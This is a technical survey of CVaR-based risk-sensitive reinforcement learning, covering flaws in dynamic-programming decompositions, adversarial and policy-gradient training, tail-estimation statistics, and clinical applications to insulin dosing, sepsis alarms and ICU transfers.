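Here V(x, y) stands for the CVaR, at level y, of the loss still to come from state x. P is the nominal probability that action a leads to the next state x′, and ℓ is the loss on that step. The adversary's factors ξ lie between 0 and 1/y and must leave the probabilities adding up to one. The algorithm works as follows:

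1. Choose a grid of levels between 0 and 1, and set V to zero at the end of the episode.
2. Moving backwards, find the adversary's most damaging factors for every state, level and action, and store the action with the lowest resulting value.
3. To run the policy, start at y = alpha and take the stored action. When the next state appears, multiply y by the adversary's factor for that state and look up the next action.

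With 20 levels, the 3,312-cell map in the route-planning experiment needs a table of only 66,240 entries. The running level y stays between 0 and 1 whatever the units of the loss, so the same grid of levels works for a pump or a power station. The table also seemed to contain the best policy for every tail level, which the designer could get by starting from a different y. Many researchers adopted the method for these reasons. Chapman and colleagues used it for their stormwater pond, and others used it to plan the movements of automated vehicles.

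### Why the recursion can return the wrong policy

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the method can fail however fine the grid is. Their smallest counterexample has one decision and is adapted here to a pump, with losses in place of rewards. Half of a patient's days are rest days, which bring 90 minutes of low glucose whatever the policy does. The other half are exercise days, when the policy chooses between a cautious plan, which always brings 100 minutes, and a bold plan, which brings 150 minutes 40% of the time and none otherwise. The tail level is 50%.

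At that level the adversary has a budget of 2, so it can set the probability of an exercise day anywhere from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest expected loss it can cause under each plan at four of these probabilities.

| Share of exercise days | Cautious plan | Bold plan | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 105 | 95 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
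| Highest over all shares | 100 | 114 | 96 |

A policy must use one plan for exercise days, and the adversary then picks the share that is worst for that plan. The cautious plan therefore has a CVaR of 100 minutes and the bold plan 114, so the best possible CVaR is 100. The recursion wrongly reverses this order. It takes the lower value in each row, which lets the policy choose a plan after the adversary has fixed the share, and then takes the highest of those values. The result is 96 minutes, which no policy can achieve.

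In this example the error affects only the reported value, as long as the designer breaks the tie at a share of 0.6 in favour of the cautious plan. Hau and colleagues also give an example in which the recursion picks the wrong action. With losses defined as 600 minus their rewards, an episode is equally likely to enter a good branch, with a loss of 400, or a bad branch with three options. The first option has a certain loss of 600, and the second has a loss of 700 or 200 with equal probability. The third does better on average but worse in its own tail. At a tail level of 50%, the second option is best, with a CVaR of 550. The recursion picks the first, whose CVaR is 600, and reports a value of 500.

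The mistake comes from the stored table, which has the policy take the certain loss at running levels up to 0.5 and the third option above that. Within the recursion, the adversary gains nothing by making the bad branch more likely, because the running level there would rise and the policy would switch. The adversary therefore leaves the probabilities alone, the level stays at 0.5, and the policy takes the certain loss every time. As a result, the worst half of the episodes all lose 600. Hau and colleagues show that this kind of error can occur at any tail level strictly between 0 and 1, and that there is no limit on how much worse the chosen action can be.

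*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* calls the difference between the reported value and the policy's real CVaR the *evaluation gap*. The paper proves that the recursion can understate the CVaR of a loss but never overstate it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The gap is zero for any policy that ignores the running level, because its actions don't change when the adversary moves that level. Some policies that use the running level also have no gap. In the example above, a table that takes the even gamble at levels of 0.5 or more and the certain loss at lower levels has a reported value of 550, which is its real CVaR.

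Whether a designer can detect an evaluation gap from the table alone remains an open question. The designer can instead run the policy in the simulator, add up each episode's loss and compute CVaR from those totals. This estimate has sampling error but no evaluation gap.

#### One policy for every level

The same example shows that one table cannot always give the best policy for every tail level. In the bad branch, the certain loss is best at a starting level of 25%, the even gamble at 50%, and the third option at 75%. In all three cases, the running level on entering the bad branch is 50%. A table stores only one action for that state and level, so it must be wrong for at least two of the three. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* concludes that designers should train a separate policy for the level they need. For a pump maker with a requirement at 0.1%,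 this rules out training one network across all running levels and then setting its starting level to 0.1% for release.

The problem also affects other budgets. For the entropic value-at-risk, which corresponds to a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence, Hau and colleagues show that an earlier published recursion gives the wrong value even for a fixed policy. They derive a recursion that evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but it also fails when used to search for the best policy. A similar recursion for VaR does work for that search. The action and the split of the tail level among the next states are both optimized in the same direction, so their order doesn't matter.

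### Tracking the loss so far

The minimisation formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev gives a recursion without this flaw. For a fixed loss level w, a policy has to minimise the average overshoot (Z − w)⁺. This is an ordinary average, so ordinary value iteration can find the best policy if the state includes how much loss the episode can still take on before it passes w. With that remaining *allowance* written as s, the recursion is

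$$U_t(x,s)=\min_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[U_{t+1}(x',\,s-\ell)\big],\qquad U_T(x,s)=(-s)^+$$

and the lowest achievable CVaR is the minimum over w of w + U₀(x₀, w)/alpha, where x₀ is the starting state. No adversary appears, so there is no order to get wrong. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexamples don't affect methods of this kind.

On an exercise day with allowance s, the cautious plan overshoots by 100 − s minutes and the bold plan by an average of 0.4 × (150 − s) minutes. The bold plan is therefore better only when less than about 67 minutes of allowance remain. At a tail level of 50%, any starting allowance from 90 to 100 minutes is optimal, so the policy chooses the cautious plan and the formula gives the correct answer of 100 minutes.

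In many control problems the table stays small, despite the usual objection that a running loss has no upper limit. If losses are never negative, every episode that has used up its allowance follows the same rule: minimise the average loss from there on. A pump that counts low glucose in five-minute steps and starts with an allowance of 120 minutes needs only 25 values of s. A power-grid problem that measures a week's unserved demand in megawatt-hours needs coarser steps of s, or a neural network that takes the allowance as an input.

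A single exact table of this kind also covers every tail level, because alpha only sets the starting allowance. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result above, which concerns policies that see the running level instead of the allowance. A neural network only approximates the table and learns best where it has the most training episodes, so training it for one level is still safer.

Rigter and colleagues recommend policies that have the lowest average loss among those with the lowest CVaR, and the table can also produce these. The designer fixes w at its best value and marks, for each state and allowance, every action that achieves the smallest average overshoot. A second backward pass then minimises the average loss using only the marked actions. On a calm day, many of a dispatcher's actions have an expected overshoot of zero, and the second pass selects the one with the lowest average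 loss.

### Training against a learned adversary

Tables become impractical when the state is a week of readings from a thousand sensors. A designer can instead train two neural networks, a policy and an adversary, against each other, as in ACReL (Godbout et al.). At each step, the policy chooses an action, and the adversary changes the probabilities of the next states within its remaining budget. The simulator then draws the next state, updates the budget by the division rule, and gives the policy a reward and the adversary the negative of that reward.

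The policy and the adversary each optimise an ordinary average, so the designer can train both with standard learning algorithms. The adversary has to stay close to its best response, because a policy trained against a weak opponent doesn't learn to be very cautious. Godbout and colleagues therefore update the adversary more often than the policy. They tried two, four and eight adversary updates per policy update and chose two.

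The main guarantee covers policies that are close to optimal. Let V\* be the expected loss when the policy and the adversary both play optimally. If a policy's expected loss against the strongest adversary within the budget is at most ε above V\*, then its CVaR at 1/eta is at most ε above the best achievable. This follows directly from the equality between CVaR and the worst-case expected loss. The adversary used in training is usually not the strongest one, and the policy's loss against any particular adversary within the budget is only a lower bound on its CVaR. Reporting the final training loss as the worst case therefore usually makes the policy look safer than it is.

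The proof that training reaches this point is weaker. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are smooth and convex, which is rarely true of a patient or a power grid. The supporting lemma also has the payoff convex in the maximising player and concave in the minimising player, the reverse of what the standard theorem requires. The guarantee for policies close to this point still holds, but there is no guarantee that a given training run will get close.

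The experiments used a small grid of cells with a strip of lava. The reward is −0.035 for each step, 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava, and an episode lasts at most 40 steps. With probability 10%, the simulator replaces the policy's move with a random one, so the short path beside the lava is risky. If the random move is equally likely to go in each of the four directions, a step beside the lava has a 2.5% chance of a slip into it. An adversary with a budget of 25 can raise that chance to 62.5%, and one with a budget of 100 can make the fall certain and have a budget of 2.5 left.

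Godbout and colleagues trained at tail levels of 100%, 4% and 1%, with ten random seeds and up to five million steps each. They compared ACReL with a method that learns the whole distribution of returns and optimises its tail. The policies from both methods kept farther from the lava as the tail level shrank. Both were slightly too cautious at 100% and 1%, while ACReL was closer to the reference policy at 4%. The adversary used most of its budget near the start, which is next to the lava. In the safer middle of the grid, it lowered the probability of a slip below 10%, which increased its remaining budget for the approach to the goal.

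Some runs of both methods still had poor policies after five million steps. Godbout and colleagues suggest that an unlucky policy may rarely reach the goal and learn only to avoid the lava. The reference policies may not be optimal, because they came from the dynamic programming method of Chow and colleagues, for which Hau and colleagues later published counterexamples. The comparison therefore shows that ACReL can learn sensible caution in a small problem, but it doesn't measure precisely how close ACReL gets to the optimum.

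### Learning only from the worst episodes

A simpler method leaves out the adversary and adjusts the policy directly. *Policy gradient* methods run a batch of episodes with a policy that chooses its actions partly at random, then make the actions from good episodes more likely and those from bad episodes less likely. For CVaR, the direction of steepest increase is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(Z-v)^+\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

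where θ stands for the policy's parameters, v is the current VaR, and π is the probability of the action a_t after history h_t. The formula comes from differentiating Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression. A small change in the policy also shifts VaR, but VaR is where that expression is lowest, so the shift has no first-order effect. The designer estimates v from the batch and moves θ in the opposite direction.

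Every episode with a loss at or below VaR has a weight of zero. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, training at 5% therefore uses only 50. At 1% it uses ten, and at the pump maker's 0.1% it uses one. If single episodes are about equally noisy, an estimate from 50 episodes is about 4.5 times as noisy as an estimate from all 1,000. A designer can enlarge the batch, but keeping 50 episodes in the tail at 0.1% takes 50,000 simulated days for every update.

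The gradient can also vanish completely. In the betting game of Mead and colleagues, a policy that bets every token each time loses everything in 74% of games. At a tail level of 20%, VaR is therefore a final holding of zero, and every game in the tail also ends with zero. No game falls below VaR, so the gradient is zero and gives no information about how to improve the policy. A half-trained pump policy that leaves the patient low all day on 10% of days would have the same problem at a tail level of 5%.

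#### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

Mead and colleagues proposed return capping as a remedy in 2025. They keep all the episodes but replace every return above a cap with the cap, then maximise the average. For losses, this means raising every loss Z below some level w to w. The average of max(Z, w) equals w + E[(Z − w)⁺], so minimising it also minimises the overshoot in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. If w is the VaR of the best policy, the capped problem has the same solution as the CVaR problem.

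Suppose returns in the betting game are capped at 16 tokens, the player's starting stake. A win of 1,024 tokens then counts as 16, and the all-in policy averages 4.2. Any policy that loses its stake less often scores higher, so even with an all-in player, the learning algorithm can use good games to find which bets avoid a loss. Before the cap, it had only identical failures to learn from.

The result depends on the cap, and the right cap is the VaR of a policy that the designer doesn't have yet. With a cap of 16, never betting is the best policy, because its holding is always 16. But at a tail level of 20%, betting one token each time has a CVaR of 16.8, so never betting is too cautious. A cap far above the correct value brings the objective close to the plain average, so the policy isn't cautious enough. The designer can start from an acceptable loss, update the cap as training improves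 the policy, and check at the end that the cap is close to the policy's measured VaR.

#### Quantile gradients

A newer remedy uses the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels between 0 and alpha. In the 1,000-day example, VaR is 120 minutes for levels below 1% and 30 minutes from there to 5%, so the 5% CVaR is (1 × 120 + 4 × 30)/5 = 48 minutes. VaR has a valid recursion, so a learning algorithm can estimate these quantiles from every step of every episode. Quantile gradients add the average quantile to the tail objective, so the 950 episodes outside the tail also help train the policy.

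The added term can guide training, but it does not replace CVaR. A single policy may not be able to minimise VaR at both 1% and 4%, so the average of separately optimised quantiles can be lower than any policy's CVaR, like the 96 minutes in the counterexample. The designer should judge the policy by the CVaR of its simulated losses, whichever extra terms the training used.

### Training at a different level from the one that counts

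The safety requirement specifies the tail-risk level for judging the policy, but the designer can train at a different level. A recent study of a related objective suggests that tuning the training level is worthwhile.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, study *exponential utility* instead of CVaR. For losses, the quantity to minimise is

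$$\frac{1}{\theta}\,\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta Z}\big]$$

where θ, now a single positive number, sets the degree of risk aversion. For small θ this is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, and larger values put more weight on the worst episodes. Their adversary changes what the policy observes, by a limited total amount over the episode. They compute a *certificate*, a bound on how bad the utility can get under any change within that limit.

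One study trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion and certified each one under both neutral and risk-averse criteria. The tests used two standard simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, and a machine-replacement problem. Risk-averse training generally gave better certificates than neutral training, especially for larger perturbations. Under both criteria, however, certified performance rose as risk aversion in training increased, then fell because the policies became too conservative.

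The result doesn't transfer directly to CVaR, but adding ln(1/alpha)/θ to a certificate on exponential utility gives one on CVaR. This works because exponential utility is the main term in the formula for entropic value-at-risk, which is never below CVaR. The resulting bound is loose. Even with no perturbation, the 5% bound for the policy in the 1,000-day example is at least its entropic value-at-risk, which is nearly twice its CVaR.

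The certificates apply to a version of the policy that adds random noise to its observations. Their derivation places the whole perturbation on the first observation, so a pump maker would have to justify using them for a sensor that drifts in the afternoon. To make the problem solvable, Li and colleagues also replace the limit on the perturbation's size with a wider divergence limit. When the sum of the absolute changes is at most ε and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the total variation can be as large as 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the spacecraft task, where σ is 0.05, an ε of 0.1 lets the adversary move 68% of the probability, and an ε of 0.25 lets it move 99%. Li and colleagues tested values of ε up to 1, and at the upper end of that range this version of the certificate is hardly different from assuming the worst possible outcome.

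The same rise and fall is plausible for CVaR, because a smaller alpha makes the gradient noisier and a larger one gives rare causes of harm less weight. A sensor fault that occurs on 0.2% of days makes up a fifth of the tail when alpha is 1% but only a twenty-fifth when it is 5%, so a policy trained at 5% may not learn to handle the fault.

A designer with a requirement at 1% could train policies at 10%, 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, estimate the CVaR of each at 1%, and keep the policy with the lowest estimate. If that is the policy trained at 5%, it still has to meet the loss limit at 1%, and the adversary's budget in the safety case is still 100.

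### How many episodes a tail estimate needs

A simulation of 10,000 patient-days leaves only 100 days in the tail at 1%. The standard error of the CVaR estimate from N episodes is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha N}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the losses inside the tail. The second term in the numerator is there because VaR is also an estimate.

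Suppose daily minutes of low glucose follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20. At the 1% level, VaR is 92 minutes and CVaR is 112. A CVaR estimate from 10,000 days has a standard error of 2.8 minutes, so the 95% interval is 112 ± 5.5 minutes. The table gives this margin as a percentage of CVaR, along with the number of episodes needed to reduce it to 5%.

| Tail level | Episodes in the tail | Margin, exponential losses | Margin, power law of index 3 | Episodes for a 5% margin (exponential / power law) |
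|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 3% | 6% | 4,000 / 13,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 5% | 13% | 10,000 / 68,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 11% | 41% | 49,000 / 680,000 |

If the losses follow a power law with an index of 2 or less, their variance is infinite and the formula doesn't apply. The interval a program prints can then look reasonable but be meaningless. A warning sign is an estimate that jumps whenever a new worst episode arrives.

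The estimate also tends to be too low, because the sample CVaR is the minimum, over w, of a sample average, and the expected value of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the expected values. In the 1,000-day example, the true CVaR at 1% is 120 minutes. A sample of 10,000 days gives 120 if it has at least 100 two-hour days and less if it has fewer, so the estimate averages about 116. The error formula doesn't work here either, because it assumes that losses vary smoothly around VaR.

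Hoeffding's inequality, which Li and colleagues use for their certificates, gives a bound that doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. It needs only the largest possible loss, which for a patient-day is 1,440 minutes. For 10,000 days at 95% confidence, with w fixed in advance at 92 minutes, the inequality adds about 1,650 minutes to the estimate of CVaR at 1%. That is longer than a day, so the bound is useless at this sample size.

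#### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* simulates bad episodes more often than they occur in reality and gives them less weight in the averages to compensate. If the designer simulates a sensor fault on 20% of days instead of 1%, each faulty day counts for a twentieth of a day. A sample of 10,000 days then contains about 2,000 faulty days instead of 100.

The adversary from training is a natural source of bad episodes. If D is the product of the adversary's factors along an episode, that episode is D times as common as under the nominal model and should have a weight of 1/D. In ACReL, this weight is the remaining budget divided by the initial one. However, the adversary may give some harmful episodes zero probability, and weighting cannot correct for episodes that are never sampled. The designer can avoid this by drawing half the episodes from the nominal model and half from the adversary's,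 and weighting each by 1/(0.5 + 0.5D), which cannot exceed 2.

An ideal adversary makes every episode in the 1% tail 100 times as likely and gives the rest zero probability. For the exponential losses above, this reduces the margin from 5.5 minutes to about 0.7, the same reduction as simulating 67 times as many days. A learned adversary will do less well. If it has found only one of two ways to harm the patient, the nominal half of the sample will contain few examples of the other, and the reported margin may be far too narrow. Importance sampling also requires access to the simulator's probabilities, and it makes the estimate of the simulated tail more precise without making the simulator more accurate.

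#### Fitting the tail

Extreme-value theory takes a different approach. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a *generalised Pareto* distribution, which has a scale b and a shape k. A shape of zero gives an exponential tail, and a positive shape gives a power law of index 1/k. The designer fits b and k to the worst few per cent of episodes and extrapolates. If a share p of episodes exceeds u,

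$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha=u+\frac{b}{k}\Big[\Big(\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big)^{k}-1\Big],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha+\frac{b+k\,(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-u)}{1-k}$$

for a nonzero k below 1, with the limit as k approaches zero covering the exponential case.

This uses the worst 500 of 10,000 days to estimate CVaR at 0.1%, where only ten days lie in the tail. The gain is smaller than it sounds. For the exponential losses, whose true CVaR at 0.1% is 158 minutes, the approximate 95% margins are:

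| Method | Margin (minutes) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten worst days | 17.5 | No special shape, but finite variance |
| Fit to the worst 500 days, shape estimated | 16 | The excesses follow a generalised Pareto distribution |
| Fit to the worst 500 days, shape fixed at zero | 9 | The tail is exponential |
| Importance sampling with an ideal adversary | 0.7 | The adversary reaches every kind of bad day |

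Estimating the shape removes almost all the benefit of the extra data. Most of the improvement in the third row comes from assuming how heavy the tail is, which is the hardest thing to determine. A fit is also unreliable when the most severe days have a different cause from the moderately bad ones, as with Britain's simultaneous power-station failures. A designer who can run the simulator for longer should do that first, and keep the fit for records of real disturbances, which nobody can produce on demand.

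### A routine for checking a trained policy

The harm a bad controller can do far outweighs the effort of simulating more episodes, so a thorough check is worthwhile. The example below assumes that CVaR at 5% must stay below 70 minutes.

1. *Separate selection from testing.* Choose among training levels, caps and seeds with one set of episodes, and compute the final figure from a fresh set. Suppose the designer trains 25 equally good policies, five levels with five seeds each, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. On average that estimate will be about two standard errors below the truth. With the 2.8-minute standard error above, this makes the winner look 5.5 minutes safer than it is.

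2. *Compare the policies on the same disturbances.* If every candidate faces the same simulated meals, exercise and sensor errors, much of the luck cancels out of the differences between them.

3. *Compare the training algorithm's own figure with the simulated one.* A reported value well below the simulated CVaR points to an evaluation gap, a weak adversary or a badly set cap. The designer should use the simulated figure in the safety case.

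4. *Test the upper limit of the estimate.* A one-sided 95% limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. With a standard error of 2.8 minutes, an estimate of 64 passes a limit of 70, since the upper limit is 68.6, but an estimate of 67 does not.

5. *Score several tail levels.* The mean and the CVaR at 5%, 1% and 0.1% all come from the same list of losses. A policy that improves at 5% but worsens at 0.1% may have traded many moderate lows for a few severe ones.

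6. *Score several budgets.* The policy in the 1,000-day example meets the limit with a budget of 2, which by the alpha/eta rule means a CVaR of 66 minutes at 2.5%. The largest budget it can withstand is alpha divided by the buffered probability of exceeding the limit, here 5%/2.25%, or about 2.2. If the records of disturbances call for a budget of 4, the policy fails.

7. *Change the simulator as well.* No budget covers faults that the simulator can't produce, so the designer should also rerun the policy with higher fault rates, larger sensor errors and faults missing from the training model.

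8. *Repeat the training with new random seeds.* The error bar on a CVaR estimate covers the luck of the simulated days but not the luck of training. If ten runs out of ten pass, the recipe could still fail up to 26% of the time at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 passes in a row to bring that down to 5%. The individual policy that goes into the device must pass the test itself, whatever the record of the others.

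The designer should repeat the whole routine after any change to the policy, the simulator or the limit, with new episodes each time, because a test set that has influenced a decision no longer gives an unbiased estimate. Records from real use can later correct the simulator, but they accumulate slowly at these tail levels because only about four of a patient's days each year fall in the worst 1%.

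## Clinical control: insulin dosing and intensive care

A patient has only a few tail days a year, so researchers who apply tail averages and adversaries to medicine use simulated patients or old hospital records. None of the studies below lets a policy treat a real patient. Some use CVaR and some use an adversary, but none chooses a tail level to cover a measured error in its model.

### CVaR on simulated patients

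Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, trained policies at a tail level of 25% on simulators of HIV and type 1 diabetes, aiming to reach a good CVaR in fewer episodes. A learner that always takes the action with the best estimated tail may never try a better one. The paper's algorithm estimates the distribution of returns for each action and moves some probability from the bottom of that distribution to the best possible value. The amount is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the learner has tried the action, which encourages it to try unfamiliar actions.

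In the HIV task, the policy picks one of four drug combinations every 20 days for 1,000 days. The original simulator has no randomness, so every episode under a given policy is the same and CVaR equals the average at any tail level. Keramati and colleagues created a tail by adding small random changes to the drugs' effectiveness, so the bad outcomes the policy learned to avoid come entirely from noise the researchers chose.

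The diabetes simulator is an open-source version of one that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of certain pre-clinical trials. A virtual patient eats five meals, and the policy chooses one of six insulin doses after each. The simulator adds a random error to the dose and sometimes delays it. The test has no unannounced meals or exercise. The researchers tuned the algorithm on one virtual adult and tested it on three others, comparing it with a learner that explores by occasionally acting at random. The table gives the share of training episodes in which glucose went dangerously low or high.

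| Virtual adult | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 003 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 004 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 005 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Optimistic exploration also reached a good CVaR sooner. But Keramati and colleagues didn't compare CVaR training with training on the average, arguing that the two have different objectives. A pump maker would want that comparison, with both policies scored on minutes of low glucose at several tail levels. Keramati and colleagues also give no reason for choosing the 25% level. That level implies a budget of 4, which they don't connect to errors in the simulator.

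The choice of loss may matter more here than the tail level. At each step the loss is the squared distance of glucose from 6 mmol/L (108 mg/dL), divided by 5 below that level and by 10 above it. A reading of 54 mg/dL therefore has about the same loss as one of 185 mg/dL, and even a reading of zero has a lower loss than one of 265 mg/dL. The worst quarter of episodes can therefore consist mainly of high glucose, in which case a smaller alpha would push the policy towards more insulin and more low glucose.

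### A tail level as an alarm setting

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) uses CVaR to raise an alarm instead of choosing a treatment. The alarm warns of *dead-ends*, states from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each hour of a patient's record, neural networks predict the distribution of outcomes under 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The method flags the patient if the CVaR for the median treatment is bad enough.

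The records cover 6,188 patients at a Boston hospital, of whom 836 died. The researchers tested the alarm on about 1,240 patients held back from training, including 167 who died, and compared it with an earlier method that uses the average outcome. The first two results columns below come from their figures, and the last is calculated from them.

| Tail level | Deaths with no flag | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who died |
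|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 80% | 16% |
| 10% | 9% | 70% | 17% |
| 25% | 14% | 51% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 34% | 26% |
| 100% | 42% | 16% | 36% |
| Earlier method | 59% | 11% | 37% |

At 5% the alarm misses few deaths, but it flags so many survivors that a flag is only weak evidence that a patient will die, given that 13.5% of all test patients died. False alarms can also do harm, because hospitals respond to such alerts in ways that range from closer monitoring to, in some cases, ending life support.

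Killian and colleagues leave the tail level, alpha, to the clinician. The choice is easier if death scores 1 and survival 0, because the CVaR is then the predicted probability of death divided by alpha, up to a maximum of 1. The table uses an alarm threshold of 0.5, so an ideal network would flag everyone whose predicted risk is at least alpha/2. At a tail level of 5%, that is anyone with at least a 2.5% risk of death. A clinician who wants to review patients from a 10% risk upward would set alpha to 20%. Only the product of tail level and threshold matters, so a level of 10% with a threshold of 0.25 flags the same patients as 5% with 0.5. The trained networks only approximate this ideal behavior.

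The improvement over the earlier method also owes less to CVaR than it may seem. Killian and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a patient who died looked riskier than one who survived. The earlier method scores 0.66 and the new one 0.79. But adding a penalty on treatments that are rare in the records raises the earlier method to 0.77, about four-fifths of the gain. The new method's alarm came about ten hours earlier on average, though the records cannot show whether an earlier warning would have saved anyone.

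### Adversaries fitted to hospital records

In *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) study when to move a patient from an ordinary ward to intensive care before the patient's condition collapses. They used 174,632 stays at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California to estimate the probabilities that patients move among ten severity groups every six hours. Their method uses no tail average, but an adversary may replace the estimates with nearby probabilities, within limits based on 95% confidence intervals.

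The intervals have half-widths between about 0.0001 and 0.001, which allow large relative changes in the probabilities of rare events. For example, a patient in group 3 has a 0.073% chance of jumping to group 9 within six hours, and intervals of this size let the adversary multiply that chance by between 1.3 and 3.7. It can do so in every six-hour period, like an adversary whose budget renews at each step.

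In a simulated hospital, the mildest version of the adversary raised deaths by 18% to 23%, and two other versions raised them by 40% to 50%. Drawing 20 sets of probabilities at random from the intervals changed deaths by at most 9%. This random variation is the usual way to check a medical model, and here it missed most of the possible harm. However, five of the mildest adversary's 130 probabilities fall slightly outside the intervals.

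Letting the adversary alter each severity group separately gave odd results, such as intensive care becoming less crowded when doctors sent more patients there. Grand-Clément and colleagues prefer a model in which eight shared factors drive all ten groups, because the same illnesses affect patients at every level of severity.

Whether a robust policy transfers more or fewer patients to intensive care depends on whose loss the designer counts. For a single patient, the robust policy transfers groups 5 to 10 instead of 6 to 10. But suppose a hospital wants to keep intensive care at most 72% full on average. Using the estimated probabilities, it would transfer groups 5 to 10, or 27% of patients. Under the worst-case probabilities, average occupancy with that policy could reach 74%. A hospital that plans for the worst case would transfer only groups 6 to 10, or 10% of patients, and stay just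 under its limit.

For type 2 diabetes, Zhang, Steimle and Denton built a robust model for choosing glucose-lowering drugs, with a budget that limits the combined deviation of the transition probabilities. It also uses an adversary without CVaR. Goyal and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) supplied the method for the intensive-care model. Its drug-dosing example assumes the size of the deviations instead of fitting it to patient data.

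### Insulin and sepsis work since 2025

Most recent work concentrates on making the data realistic. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) provides a dataset of 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive-care patients. It counts each glucose measurement as a decision point, because that is when a clinician would ask for advice. The 2025 benchmark MIMIC-Sepsis instead groups events into four-hour blocks, which Frost and Harris argue can make a policy look safer than it is. The trial policies in *Insulin4RL* maximise average reward, without CVaR or an adversary.

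That reward penalises lows more heavily than Keramati's does, scoring 54 mg/dL about the same as 232. But outside a range of roughly 77 to 165 mg/dL, the penalty grows only a tenth as fast as it does inside. The reward falls by 0.64 points between the ideal level and 54 mg/dL, and by only 0.18 more between 54 and 40. A designer who took CVaR of this reward would still give little weight to how deep a low goes.

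Simulated tests have also become more varied. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses 30 virtual patients, a third of them children and a third adolescents, with decisions at irregular times. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hides each patient's physiology from the policy and lets patients ignore its advice. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces 288 simulated weeks of one virtual adult to 15 states. Only one state covers glucose below 54 mg/dL, so a policy in that model must treat readings of 53 and 30 the same way.

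| Study | CVaR | Adversary | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keramati and colleagues | Yes, at 25% | No | Simulated patients |
| Killian and colleagues | Yes, at many levels | No | Hospital records |
| Grand-Clément and colleagues | No | Yes | Simulated hospital fitted to records |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | Model fitted to records |
| Frost and Harris | No | No | Hospital records |

### Learning from clinicians' past choices

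A policy trained on records can learn only from treatments that clinicians gave. Testing it is harder, because the records contain the outcomes of the clinicians' decisions, not the policy's. The insulin episodes in the Frost and Harris data average about 28 decisions each. If a new policy agreed with the clinicians on 80% of decisions, independently of one another, it would match them throughout about 0.2% of episodes, or 26 of 13,652. That is too few to estimate the worst 1% of outcomes, since 1% of 26 episodes is about a quarter of one episode.

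Frost and Harris avoid this problem with *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a network to predict a policy's future reward one decision at a time and so uses all the data. But the method estimates average future reward, and it relies on the network's extrapolation for doses that clinicians rarely gave. The data also exclude changes of more than 5.5 units an hour, to keep policies within a safer range. They therefore lack the evidence about larger changes that a designer needs to estimate the tail.

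The way clinicians choose treatments can also make estimates of a policy's benefit misleading. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies, one of which recommended hourly glucose targets for patients with sepsis and estimated that following them would cut 90-day mortality from 31% to 24.7%. Patients whose glucose is easy to control may be less ill, in which case meeting the targets would save fewer lives than estimated.

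Severe outcomes are rare even in large databases. The sepsis alarm missed 5% of deaths at its most cautious setting, but that is eight of 167 patients, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 9%. Because deaths are rare, researchers often add more frequent signals, such as blood oxygen, and then have to decide how much each signal counts. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained policies for ventilator settings on 1,118 covid-19 admissions. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good at first, but 44% of those did poorly when the researchers changed the weight of survival against the other signals.

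Roggeveen and colleagues also limit the policy to settings one step away from the current one. This keeps the policy close to decisions in the records and lets a bedside clinician check it at a glance.

### The worst days of one patient and the worst-off patients

The worst 1% of days can be spread across many patients or concentrated in a few. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients followed for 100 days, or 10,000 patient-days per group. In the first, every patient has two hours of dangerously low glucose on a single day. In the second, one patient has two hours every day and the other 99 have none. CVaR at 1% over all the days in a group, the *pooled* tail, is 120 minutes for both, but the first group needs a better policy for rare events and the second needs different treatment for one patient.

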